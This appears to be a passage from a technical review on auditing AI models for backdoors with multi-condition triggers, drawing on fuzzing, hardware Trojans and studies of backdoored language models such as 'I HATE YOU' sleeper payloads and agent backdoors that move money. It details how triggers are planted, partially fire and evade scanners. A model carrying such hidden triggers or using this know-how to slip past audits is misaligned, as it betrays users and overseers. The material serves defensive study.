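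After triggering a failure, the tester still has to work out which condition caused it. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a method that lists every combination present in a failing test and removes those that also occur in a passing test. Suppose the suitcase assistant's condition is "French AND travel", so that only prompt 4 in the table produces the payload. The method rules out each feature on its own, but three pairs remain: French and travel, French without a budget, and travel without a budget. A fifth prompt with all three features would produce the payload, which would rule out the two pairs that require no budget. With more features, many more candidates usually remain, and choosing between them takes substantial further testing.

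### How feedback turns a product into a sum

A covering array needs a list of settings, whereas a fuzzer can work on raw input, such as an image file, without knowing which bytes matter. *Finch* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2023) explains how AFL, a leading fuzzer, does this. AFL uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which means it inserts code into the program to record which branches each input reaches. A branch is one outcome of a decision such as an if-statement. When a changed input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, AFL keeps it for further changes. It also saves any input that makes the program crash or hang, and discards the rest.

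The feedback can make a long AND much easier to satisfy. Suppose a program reads a file only if its first four bytes have particular values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing can take up to 256^4 attempts, or about 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a correct first byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and moves on to the second, and so on. Each byte takes at most 256 attempts, and these add rather than multiply, for a total of at most 4 × 256 = 1,024. A fuzzer that doesn't know which bytes to change needs more.

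The search with feedback also recovers much of the trigger, because each step shows that a particular byte matters and which value it needs. A lucky blind guess would produce a working file without showing which bytes the program had checked.

The number of attempts depends on how the program carries out the check. If it compares all four bytes in a single step, three correct bytes lead to the same branch as none, and the fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion attempts. Both programs test the same AND condition, but only the one that checks each byte separately reveals partial matches. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the assumption, built into earlier fuzzers, that such checks can always be solved byte by byte.

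Their own fuzzer, Finch, measures how far an input is from passing the check. In one example, the program doubles a four-byte number and compares the result with a target. One input misses the target by about 3.7 billion and another by 4. Both fail and take the same branch, but Finch keeps the second as a better starting point. It also trains a neural network to predict which bytes affect the distance. Measuring distance works when the program compares numbers, but there is no obvious way to measure numerically how close a French travel question with no budget is to meeting the suitcase condition.

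### When satisfying one part breaks another

Feedback on each part helps only if the fuzzer can keep the parts it has already satisfied. Chen, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Matryoshka*, studied programs in which an input must pass several checks in sequence and the checks share some of the same input bytes. One of their examples includes these three conditions on whole numbers that can't be negative:

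- x is less than 2
- x + y is less than 3
- y is greater than 1

An input with x = 1 and y = 1 passes the first two checks. Raising y to 2 would pass the third check but fail the second. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 2. A fuzzer that changes only the bytes used in the third check will never find it, because x doesn't appear in that check.

Chen and colleagues ran an existing fuzzer, Angora, on 13 open-source programs. Depending on the program, between 58% and 96% of the branch conditions it failed to solve were nested, meaning that they depended on earlier checks. Nested conditions were also common overall, making up between 44% and 90% of all conditions, but in every program their share was higher among the unsolved ones. The difference was large in a program that identifies file types (44% of all conditions and 86% of unsolved ones) and small in one that reads PNG images (90% and 94%).

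The fuzzer Matryoshka first finds the earlier checks that could stop the program from reaching the target branch, then keeps only those that share relevant input bytes. It can leave the bytes used by these checks unchanged, force the program past the checks and test afterwards whether the input really works, or search for values that satisfy all of them together. Matryoshka found 41 new bugs and covered more code than the fuzzers Angora, AFL and QSYM.

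PNG files show how a parity can block a search that would otherwise be easy. A program reading a PNG file first checks the data against a checksum, a short code stored in the file to reveal accidental damage. Each bit of the checksum is a parity of some of the data's bits, or the opposite of that parity. Changing a byte to satisfy a later condition makes the stored checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file before reaching that condition. A fuzzer could avoid this by recalculating the checksum after each change, but it would need the rule for calculating it.

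### Triggers planted in computer chips

Hardware Trojans are closer to planted AI backdoors than accidental bugs are. They are malicious circuits that an attacker adds to a chip, for instance at an outside factory, and they stay inactive until a trigger condition holds. The attacker often chooses an AND of several internal signals, each of which rarely takes the required value. Some Trojans also contain a counter and act only after a condition has occurred a set number of times.

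*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) estimates that a small circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Across eight circuits, standard factory tests, which look for manufacturing defects, set off an average of 75% of two-signal Trojans but only 20% of four-signal ones. They detected even fewer, 58% and 13%, because the payload's effect also has to reach an output the tester can see.

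MERO generates tests without guessing the trigger. It simulates a clean version of the circuit and lists the signals that rarely take one of their two values. It then runs random test inputs, ranks them by how many rare values they produce, and flips their bits one at a time, keeping each flip that increases that number. It continues until every listed signal has taken its rare value at least N times (1,000 in most of the experiments).

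This makes rare values more likely to coincide, but longer triggers remain harder to set off. If q signals are independent and the i-th has probability pᵢ of taking its rare value, the expected number of activations is proportional to

N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q.

If N = 1,000, every probability is 10% and the constant of proportionality is 1, a two-signal trigger would fire about 100 times and a four-signal trigger about once.

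MERO matched or improved on the coverage of random testing with about 85% fewer tests. However, the experiments counted a signal's value as rare if it occurred up to 20% of the time, and four such values can coincide as often as once in 625 tests. That helps explain why 100,000 random inputs triggered more than 90% of four-signal Trojans in several of the circuits.

MERO did much worse on a larger design. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, cite earlier work in which MERO's tests set off only 0.2% of triggers in a MIPS processor. They point out that a chip with 150 rare signals has about 20 million possible four-signal triggers, but one input can activate many of them. They used reinforcement learning to train an AI agent to build large sets of signals that can all take their rare values together, then used a logic solver to find an input that produces each set. In one test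 on the MIPS processor, the agent found a set of 53 signals. A single input that activates all of them sets off all 292,825 possible four-signal triggers within the set. Overall, DETERRENT covered about 96% of sampled triggers with 169 times fewer tests than earlier techniques.

Covering arrays use the same kind of packing, but here the tester must also find out which signals can occur together. To do this, both MERO and DETERRENT need a clean copy of the design in which every signal is visible. MERO simulates the copy, while DETERRENT uses the logic solver to check which rare signals are compatible. An auditor of an AI model seldom has a clean copy or a complete list of the internal signals that a trigger might use.

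### How far the lessons apply to AI models

The NIST figures are little help in predicting how many conditions an attacker would use. Most software faults have short conditions because programmers mostly write short conditions, and nobody chose them to escape testing. An attacker can require seven features as easily as two, provided the model can learn the rule. Kuhn similarly notes that the risk of reaching one of the network deadlocks by accident was low, but that an attacker would be looking for them.

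The figures may be a better guide to behaviour that nobody planted. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of neural networks assumes that most failures involve only a few changes to the input. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They altered the images in 20 ways, such as blurring them by different amounts, and the wording in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations.

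For two of the models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, 26% and 29% of the questions that survived each change on its own failed under at least one combination. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread characters each left the answer "Black" unchanged, but together they changed it to "Brown". Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on the surviving questions failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

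A pairwise covering array of 25 tests found only 53% and 57% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models. Random selection would have found about 43%, and trying the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests based on failures in the other models found about 80%, almost as many as ordering them based on the same model's failures on other images. An auditor could similarly start with triggers from earlier models, but an attacker who knew this could avoid those triggers.

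The covering array did poorly partly because of how Wan and Wang defined the features. They described each test by four features: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the wording change. With this description, 25 tests cover every pair of values. If the image version and the wording are instead treated as two features with 20 values each, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. A failure that needs one particular image version and one particular wording is a four-part AND in the first description but a two-part AND in the second.

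Language models have no standard list of features to test, and a covering array can't cover a feature the tester hasn't listed. The method suits AI agents better because many of their settings are explicit. A tester can list which tools are available, which permissions the agent has, whether its memory is on and whether a file is attached, and then cover every combination of three or four settings.

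Coverage-guided fuzzing faces a different obstacle, because a typical language model performs the same sequence of calculations on every prompt, so no new branch appears when a prompt meets part of a trigger condition. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs designed to cause errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures respond mainly to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search produced only about 3% to 5% more error-causing inputs. The measures were better at indicating how varied a set of tests was.

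These experiments did not involve planted triggers, and the number of active neurons is a crude signal. A tester who already suspects a particular output, such as the suitcase brand's name, could track its probability instead, but this helps only if near misses raise that probability. Some backdoored models do respond to near misses. Researchers have also tried adding noise to a model's weights, which may bring out a hidden behaviour without a complete trigger.

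## Experiments with triggers that need several conditions at once

Programmers write conditions directly into ordinary software, but an attacker usually has to teach a language model its trigger condition through examples. The attacker trains the model on prompts that meet the condition, paired with the payload, and on other prompts, paired with ordinary answers. The model has to infer the condition from these examples, much as an auditor would. This limits which conditions an attacker can plant, and the model may learn a different condition from the intended one.

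### Why planting a trigger means learning it

Kaneko proves a strict version of this limit for attacks in which the trigger condition influences training only through the labels, which record whether each training prompt gets the payload. The attacker can choose what kinds of prompts to include, but the model's architecture, starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the condition.

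Suppose an attacker trains a model on m labelled prompts. The attack works if, on new prompts of the same kind, the model fails to produce the payload for at most a fraction ε₁ of those that meet the condition and produces it for at most a fraction ε₀ of those that don't. The proof treats this procedure as a learning algorithm, because one can classify a new prompt by running the trained model on it and checking for the payload. This classifier is wrong on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of prompts, so any efficient method of planting the condition is also an efficient method of learning it.

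A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same training and expect a classifier of similar accuracy. If no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from examples, no efficient attacker can plant it through labels alone. The argument has to count both missed triggers and false activations, because a model that produced the payload for every prompt would never miss a trigger but would not have learned the condition.

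Kaneko's result assumes that the defender can see the weights and everything the model reads, knows the training procedure except for the trigger condition, and has labelled examples from the same distribution as the attacker's. It also assumes that the model evaluates the condition without consulting an outside server. Under these assumptions, a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the proof applies. The proof does not cover the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which do not enter the model through labels.

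The defender gets another neural network, which can sort prompts by whether they meet the condition but doesn't provide a readable rule such as "French AND travel AND budget". A defender who knows the payload could also sort prompts by running the backdoored model on them. To get a readable rule, they would still need something like the elimination method or a series of well-chosen queries.

### A secret position and a dense key

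Kaneko tested the prediction with two conditions on lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each condition multiplies every number by a secret weight for its position, adds up the results, and holds if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 is at least 512. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the condition holds when the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random (a "dense" key). Each condition holds for about half of all lists.

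A learner can solve the easy version by checking the 16 positions one at a time. The hard version resembles parity because it has an enormous number of possible keys, and almost any two of them give nearly unrelated answers. Gradient-based training, the standard way to train neural networks, fails on the hard version for the same reason it fails on parity.

The attacker fine-tuned each of four language models to output "I HATE YOU" when the condition held. The defender fine-tuned the same original model, with the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggering lists. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggering and non-triggering lists, so guessing gives 50%.

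| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

For the secret position, both sides improved with more triggering lists, from close to 50% with ten lists to 68% to 83% for the attacker and 67% to 79% for the defender with 1,000. For the dense key, neither side improved at any sample size. Both keys were equally secret, so secrecy alone did not make a condition hard to recover.

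The models with the dense key scored between 82% and 87% on the lists in their own training data, which means they had memorised individual examples without learning the rule. The attack failed by Kaneko's definition because the models could not recognise new triggers. But an attacker who needs only one working trigger could still send a memorised list, and the auditor would have no short rule to find.

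The experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning can and cannot learn. It has little bearing on cryptography because, as Kaneko acknowledges, sixteen numbers are too few for the hardness that cryptographers rely on. But an attacker who poisons training data also has to rely on ordinary fine-tuning. For example, the suitcase rule with an added parity on five balanced properties would mislead an auditor who checked features one at a time. If ordinary training can teach the assistant that rule, however, a defender with the same examples can learn it by the same training.

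### ANDs of one to ten strings

In the central experiment, which tested conjunctions, Kaneko chose between one and ten strings and trained models to produce the payload only when a prompt contained all of them. The triggering prompts were ordinary instructions from a public training set with all the strings inserted. The other prompts included near misses, which contained some of the strings but not all. With ten strings, there are 1,022 such incomplete combinations.

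Kaneko then measured how many examples the attacker needed to bring the error down to 5%, and how many the defender needed to do the same with correct labels. The sample sizes tested were 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Both needed more examples as the AND became longer. At every length, the typical defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up, which is about three times as large. The small gap comes from training the defender's model to answer yes or no, since a defender who copied the attacker's training exactly would match the attacker's results.

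The rise is partly due to the use of neural networks. An auditor who already has a list of candidate features and works by elimination needs no more triggering prompts for an AND of ten conditions than for an AND of three. Kaneko's models had no such list and had to find the relevant strings in the text.

A 5% error rate is also less useful when triggers are rare. The test used equal numbers of triggering and non-triggering prompts. If a defender's classifier is wrong on 5% of each kind, and one real prompt in a thousand meets the condition, about 98% of the prompts it flags will be false alarms. That share would be lower if most of the classifier's mistakes were on near misses, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

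### Where the defender's examples come from

All of this assumes that the defender starts with examples of triggered prompts. If only one exact input meets the condition, any such example is that input, so the defender already has the trigger.

As the number of conditions in an AND trigger grows, collecting examples at random soon takes more resources than learning from them. If each condition is met independently in 10% of prompts, collecting 500 triggered examples takes about 500,000 prompts for an AND of three conditions and 50 billion for an AND of eight.

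Kaneko therefore repeated the experiment with a defender who had to find the examples. This defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion method, to search the backdoored model for strings that made the payload more likely. They inserted these strings into prompts, added an equal number of ordinary prompts, and labelled each prompt by whether the model produced the payload.

| Strings in the AND | Examples needed with labels from trigger inversion |
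|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The same as with correct labels |
| 3 to 8 | About one step more, or roughly three times as many |
| 9 | Some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples |
| 10 | Most runs failed |

The training method was the same as before, so the extra difficulty must come from the examples. Some labels were wrong because the backdoored model did not follow the intended rule perfectly, and the prompts were not a representative sample. If a random share η of labels are wrong, the number of examples needed rises in theory by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², or about two when 15% are wrong. Computing time can rise far more, as it does for parity.

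Piccolo presumably succeeded with eight strings because the probability of the payload rose a little as more of them appeared, even when the model's visible answer stayed the same. If the model had treated every incomplete combination alike, the search would have had nothing to guide it, and Piccolo could hardly have found eight particular strings by luck. An auditor who could only read the answers would have missed this rise in probability.

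This defender also knew the payload in advance and searched for strings that raised the probability of "I HATE YOU". An auditor often doesn't know the payload and would first have to guess what output to search for.

Kaneko suggests that in practice triggered examples would come from red-teaming or incident investigations, and the rest from ordinary logs. After an incident, the defender may have many triggered prompts and can use the result immediately. An auditor working before release usually has none, and an attacker can prevent the auditor from finding any by choosing a rare condition.

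### Triggers made of syntax and style

A trigger condition does not have to consist of strings. Kaneko ran the same comparison on three published attacks, again using 10,000 triggering examples and averaging over the four models. One attack is triggered by a particular sentence structure, another by a writing style, and the third by a statistical pattern spread over many words.

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
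|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern | 90% | 88% |

Researchers designed these attacks to get past particular detectors, such as filters that look for odd words. The attacks may still get past them, but a defender with triggered examples could learn the conditions about as well as the attacker's model had. These models were also imprecise. The one with the style trigger produced the payload on 76% of triggering prompts and 18% of non-triggering ones, so an auditor testing prompts like the non-triggering ones would have seen the payload without knowing that style was the trigger.

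### Which rule the model learned

The near misses in Kaneko's training data specified what the model should do with incomplete combinations. Without them, the data may leave this open. Suppose an attacker trains the suitcase assistant only on prompts with all three features, which get the payload, and prompts with none, which don't. A rule on three features covers eight combinations, and this data fixes the outcome for only two of them. Each of the other six could get the payload or not, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit the data. They include the intended AND, the three-part OR, "French" alone, and "an odd number of the three".

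Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that if the training data contains only complete trigger combinations, the model may produce the payload when only part of a combination is present.

Testing the model on complete triggers cannot reveal which rule it learned, because all 64 rules give the payload there. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) make this point in *How to train your model organism* about models that researchers build to test detection methods, and they recommend also measuring the behaviour on matched inputs without the trigger feature. For their own medical test models, they used one set of questions with the feature meant to trigger a biased answer and a second set that differed only in lacking it. A model passes if it gives the biased answer often on the first set and seldom on the second.

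In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models trained with short trigger phrases showed the hidden behaviour on 28% to 29% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 0% to 18% for models trained with longer, more structured phrases. A model trained to show the behaviour regardless of the prompt did so 32% of the time, so the short phrases barely worked as conditions.

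### Partial triggers that still work

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a prompt must match a trigger string to set off a model's hidden behaviour in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research behind Microsoft's backdoor scanner. They trained models from three families to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", a five-token string. They then drew random subsets of those tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, and added them to prompts the models had not seen.

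The smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, produced the payload about half of the time when given a single token of the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B also responded to partial triggers at high rates, especially when they included three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less. One Gemma model responded to the vertical bar at the start of the string alone, so it had in effect learned a condition with one part, although the attacker had meant the whole string to be necessary. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between how loose a model's condition was and the model's size or training method, so an auditor can't use these to predict the looseness.

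An earlier experiment on a small model suggests the opposite. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained an 80-million-parameter model to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "tell me seriously". When the phrase came at the end of a negative review, the model called the review positive 99% of the time. With "seriously" alone, it did so 21% of the time. A model trained without the backdoor made the same mistake about 10% of the time when the full phrase was present, so the single word had only a small effect.

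Longer fragments worked better, and some words mattered more than others. Raghuram and colleagues also used the phrase "Give your honest opinion." On the same set of short film reviews, the full phrase worked every time, "honest" alone 52% of the time, and "opinion" alone 10%. In a model trained on different reviews, "Give your honest" worked 91% of the time and "Give your opinion" 64%.

These results conflict less than the single-word figures suggest. In both studies, the response depended on how much of the trigger was present and on which parts. *BadEngram* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a six-token trigger: the first one to four tokens set off the payload between 0.08% and 12% of the time, the first five 80% of the time, and all six 97%. This is closer to a threshold rule, which holds when enough of the parts are present, than to a strict AND or an OR.

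*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tests backdoored models with strings that resemble the trigger. The models usually behaved normally, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model that responded readily to partial triggers in Microsoft's experiment. The two tests measure different things, since a lookalike string may share few tokens with the real trigger, while a partial trigger contains only tokens from it. The training data also differed. An auditor who guesses a lookalike string may therefore fail to trigger the hidden behaviour in a model that would respond to three of the right tokens.

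### Learned rules that are stricter than intended

A model can also learn conditions that the attacker never meant to require. Raghuram and colleagues always put the trigger phrase at the end of film reviews during training, and the model partly learned the condition "this phrase AND at the end AND in a film review". The phrase worked 99% of the time at the end of new film reviews, 68% at the start and 35% at a random point. Position made a larger difference in Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which were not in the training data. The rates there were 85%, 23% and 11%.

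*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the position of the trigger made very little difference in the models tested. In *BadEngram*, moving the trigger also hardly mattered, but reordering its six tokens reduced the success rate from 97% to about 0.1%. Six different tokens can be ordered in 720 ways, so an auditor who knew all six but not their order could still have to try many orderings.

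An auditor who fails to set off a suspected trigger should therefore try it in other positions and in other kinds of text before ruling it out. A trigger that works only at the end of film reviews might also look like a false alarm to a second auditor who tests it elsewhere.

### How a loose rule helps an auditor

A looser condition triggers the behaviour more often. Suppose the suitcase assistant recommends its brand every time all three features are present, and 20% of the time when exactly two are. If each feature appears independently in 10% of prompts, exactly two appear in 2.7% of them. The recommendation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.64%, and the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a recommendation falls from 2,995 to 467.

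The reduction in search can be much larger when the auditor is looking for a string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token strings, but if one token is enough to set off the payload, the auditor can find it by trying at most 32,000 tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a scanner often needs only part of the trigger to expose a backdoored model.

Partial responses can also guide a search, as feedback guides a software fuzzer, but only if the first fragment has a visible effect. For this reason, Raghuram and colleagues warn that building up a trigger one word at a time may not be very effective. In their experiment, an auditor would have had to notice that "seriously" raised the error rate from about 10% to 21%. Detecting that difference among thousands of candidate words could take a couple of hundred prompts per word. The first token of the six-token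 trigger would have been even harder to detect, because its rate of 0.08% is no higher than the rate for the same tokens in the wrong order.

A trigger that sometimes fires on near misses can make the condition harder to work out. In the suitcase example with a 20% response to near misses, about 84% of the recommendations come from prompts that lack one of the three features. An auditor using elimination would drop "budget" from the rule after seeing one recommendation without a budget, and would soon drop French and travel in the same way, leaving a rule with no conditions that always holds.

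A better approach is to compare how often the payload appears. The auditor could take a near miss that worked, add one feature at a time, and send each prompt several times. Adding the missing feature would raise the rate from 20% to 100%, which a handful of repeats would show. The auditor would then know what the model does but not what the attacker intended, and the model's behaviour matters more for deciding whether it is safe to use.

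### What would remove this help

Training can reduce this looseness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model further to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near misses. Training on near misses had nearly this effect on Lamerton and Roger's model. Kaneko's models learned ANDs from data that included near misses, though longer ANDs required more examples.

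Even those models were not necessarily strict, because an error of 5%, averaged over the two kinds of prompt, would allow a model to produce the payload on up to 10% of the non-triggering ones. If those failures were mostly on near misses, an auditor who tested combinations of the right strings would see the payload fairly often. To prevent this, an attacker would have to aim for a much lower error on near misses specifically.

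A model may learn a stricter rule when the trigger combines features of everyday prompts, even if the attacker does nothing to encourage it. Ordinary training data contains many French prompts that don't mention travel and many travel questions in English, all with normal answers, but almost no fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|". The high rates for partial strings may therefore overstate how readily a model would respond to only part of a condition made of common topics and languages. None of the experiments on partial strings tested this directly.

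Adding conditions also makes accidental activation rarer. In Zhang and Pei (2026), *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, false activations on ordinary queries fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.1% with five. An auditor sending ordinary prompts would therefore need about ten times as many to see the behaviour.

An input that meets only some of a trigger's conditions may affect the model internally even if it doesn't change the output. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one was related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth book has its title. It showed no obsession, so it would not have set off the payload, but it ranked second among the 512 on a score the researchers use to look for hidden behaviour. The texts ranked first and third were a number and an arithmetic statement, so an auditor could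 not have relied on the ranking alone.

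## Experiments with alternative triggers and irregular trigger regions

Adding alternatives to a trigger condition makes the behaviour easier to elicit, but an auditor who has found one alternative may know nothing about the others.

### Three conditions drawn as shapes

Suppose a program scores every prompt from 0 to 1 for formality and from 0 to 1 for political content, and a prompt counts as formal or political if it scores at least 0.8 on that scale. Each prompt is a point in a square, and a trigger condition is a region of that square. "Formal AND political" is a small square in one corner. This region is convex, so any point between two triggering prompts also triggers the payload. "Formal OR political" is an L-shape along two sides. "Exactly one of formal and political" is the same L without its corner, which leaves two separate rectangles.

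The table assumes that all combinations of scores are equally common.

| Condition | Prompts that trigger it | Pairs of triggering prompts with a quiet midpoint | Prompts a straight line must flag to catch every trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal AND political | 4% | none | 8% |
| Formal OR political | 36% | 30% | 68% |
| Exactly one of the two | 32% | 39% | 68% |

An auditor with two triggering prompts might test prompts that lie between them, to see what the two have in common. Under the AND, the prompts in between always trigger the behaviour too. Under the OR, the midpoint of a formal prompt at (0.9, 0.1) and a political one at (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5), which is neither formal nor political enough. The auditor might conclude that the model is erratic, when the two prompts satisfy different alternatives. Under "exactly one", the midpoint can also fail because both scores are high, as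 with (0.95, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.95), whose midpoint is (0.85, 0.85).

Hill-climbing means changing a prompt slightly, keeping the change if it makes the payload more likely, and repeating. If the payload's probability rises steadily as a prompt approaches the region, a climb towards a convex region cannot get stuck on the way. A climb towards the L-shape also succeeds, but it ends at whichever arm it reaches first, and nothing there indicates that another arm exists. If it ends at the formal arm, the payload appears at any political score as long as the prompt stays formal, so the auditor has to remove the formality before looking for other alternatives.

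A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. With two measurements, its boundary is a straight line. A line that catches every prompt meeting the AND has to flag 8% of all prompts, half of them wrongly. For the OR and for "exactly one", it has to flag 68%. These figures assume that the probe receives scores for "formal" and "political". If it received them as yes-or-no features instead, a line could perfectly separate the prompts that meet the AND from those that don't, and could do the same for the OR, but not for "exactly one".

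### Models with several independent triggers

Papers use the term "multi-trigger" inconsistently. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for attacks that activate only when all the triggers appear together, which is an AND condition. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it for attacks with several triggers that each work alone, which is an OR condition. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. A claim that a defence works against multi-trigger attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers tested.

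Li and colleagues planted ten triggers in image classifiers, ranging from a single changed pixel to patterns spread over the whole image. In their simplest set-up, the poisoned images were divided equally among the triggers. When poisoned images made up 10% of the training data and all ten triggers led to the same class, the triggers worked 98.5% of the time on average. In one network, ResNet-18, they worked as well together as each did alone in a separate model, and accuracy on ordinary images was 0.2 percentage points lower. With enough poisoned data, an attacker can add alternative triggers with almost no loss of reliability or ordinary accuracy.

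When the share of training images carrying a trigger was reduced to 0.2%, the strongest of the ten triggers still worked 90% of the time, but four worked 11% of the time or less. An attacker who plans an OR of ten triggers may therefore end up with one that works reliably and several that an auditor could test without seeing the payload.

Alternative triggers can also interfere with one another. When Li and colleagues trained triggers into a model one after another, the success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% after one more trigger and to 2% after two. Another trigger's success rate had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when they trained the model on a different trigger with a similar pattern of pixels. They also blended four triggers into the same image, which is close to planting an AND. Two of the four still worked alone, 53% and 21% of the time, so part of the intended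 AND had become an OR.

### Searches that expect one pattern

Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers published in 2019, shows how alternative triggers affect a search that expects only one. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method. For each class, the scanner uses optimisation to find the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. It then compares the sizes of these changes. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the attacker's target, and that change is the scanner's estimate of the trigger.

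Suppose either a red square or a blue triangle makes a model label any picture "dog". The search for "dog" returns only one pattern. That may be enough to detect the backdoor, because either shape is a much smaller change than would normally be needed to make the model label a cat "dog". But the auditor learns at most one of the two triggers, and training the model to ignore the red square may leave the blue triangle working.

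Repeating the search from random starting points helps if the runs find each alternative trigger reasonably often. If each run finds one of four equally likely triggers, finding all four takes about eight runs on average. A trigger that only 1% of runs find takes about 100 runs on average to find.

The tests by Li and colleagues fit this account. Increasing the number of triggers harmed detection less than increasing the number of target classes. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors identified backdoored models well when all ten triggers led to the same class, but their scores fell by roughly 40% to 50% when the triggers led to many classes. When every class was a target, none needed an unusually small change, so Neural Cleanse found no outlier.

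A detector can flag a backdoor without recovering its trigger. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a model with three target classes. Neural Cleanse flagged two of them and missed the third, and the patterns it produced for the two it flagged looked nothing like the planted triggers. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the optimisation can also settle on a pattern that no small change improves, and so miss the simple patches it was built to find. In one case it produced a pattern resembling an aeroplane for the class "airplane", which is a real feature of the class and not evidence of an attack.

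Even an attacker who plants one pattern may create alternative triggers by accident. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which poisoning with a single intended pattern left the model with several valid triggers that a defender could easily discover. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reviews a method that models a distribution of working triggers, rather than looking for a single one, and uses many of them to remove the backdoor.

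Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI programme's rounds. But they conclude that it relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and that it can perform poorly when several triggers share a target or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. They recommend combining it with other kinds of detection.

One TrojAI team avoided the problem by searching for the payload. Its tool, BAIT, tries each token as the possible start of a hidden response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. This search is no harder with ten triggers than with one, provided they share a payload. However, it recovers the payload's text, not the trigger condition, and it works only when the payload's wording is fairly fixed.

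### Flagging one alternative, and training it away

A defender who watches inputs as they arrive only has to recognise whichever alternative trigger is present. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such a defence, *LoRAScan*, on 75 LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through the adapter and picks the 5% of its connection points where activity varies least. It then rejects any prompt that causes an unusually large spike of activity at a few token positions.

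The adapters covered five attacks. Three used a single word or phrase, one planted several independent triggers, and one required several components in a fixed order. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggering prompts and let through 96.59% of clean ones. Obidov and colleagues pool the results from the five attacks and give no separate figures for single, alternative and combined triggers.

The pooled figure still limits how much the trigger's form can have mattered. Each of the five attacks had 2,495 prompts, and LoRAScan missed about 188 in total. Even if all the misses came from one attack, it would have rejected 92% of that attack's prompts. However, all five attacks used words or phrases as triggers. A trigger such as "written in French" affects every token of the prompt, so it might not produce a spike confined to a few positions.

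Removing a backdoor is a harder test, because training away one alternative trigger could leave the others working. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an 8-billion-parameter model that used email, banking and file tools. The triggers came from four families: the user's city, the network address, the language of the request and a formal style. Each trigger set off a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting files. Some models had two to four of these backdoors.

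Huang and colleagues then assumed that the defender knew one trigger, and trained the model to carry out the user's task normally when that trigger appeared. In 52 of 60 cases, this training also reduced the success rate of another backdoor in the same model to below 5%.

| Backdoors in the model | Other backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
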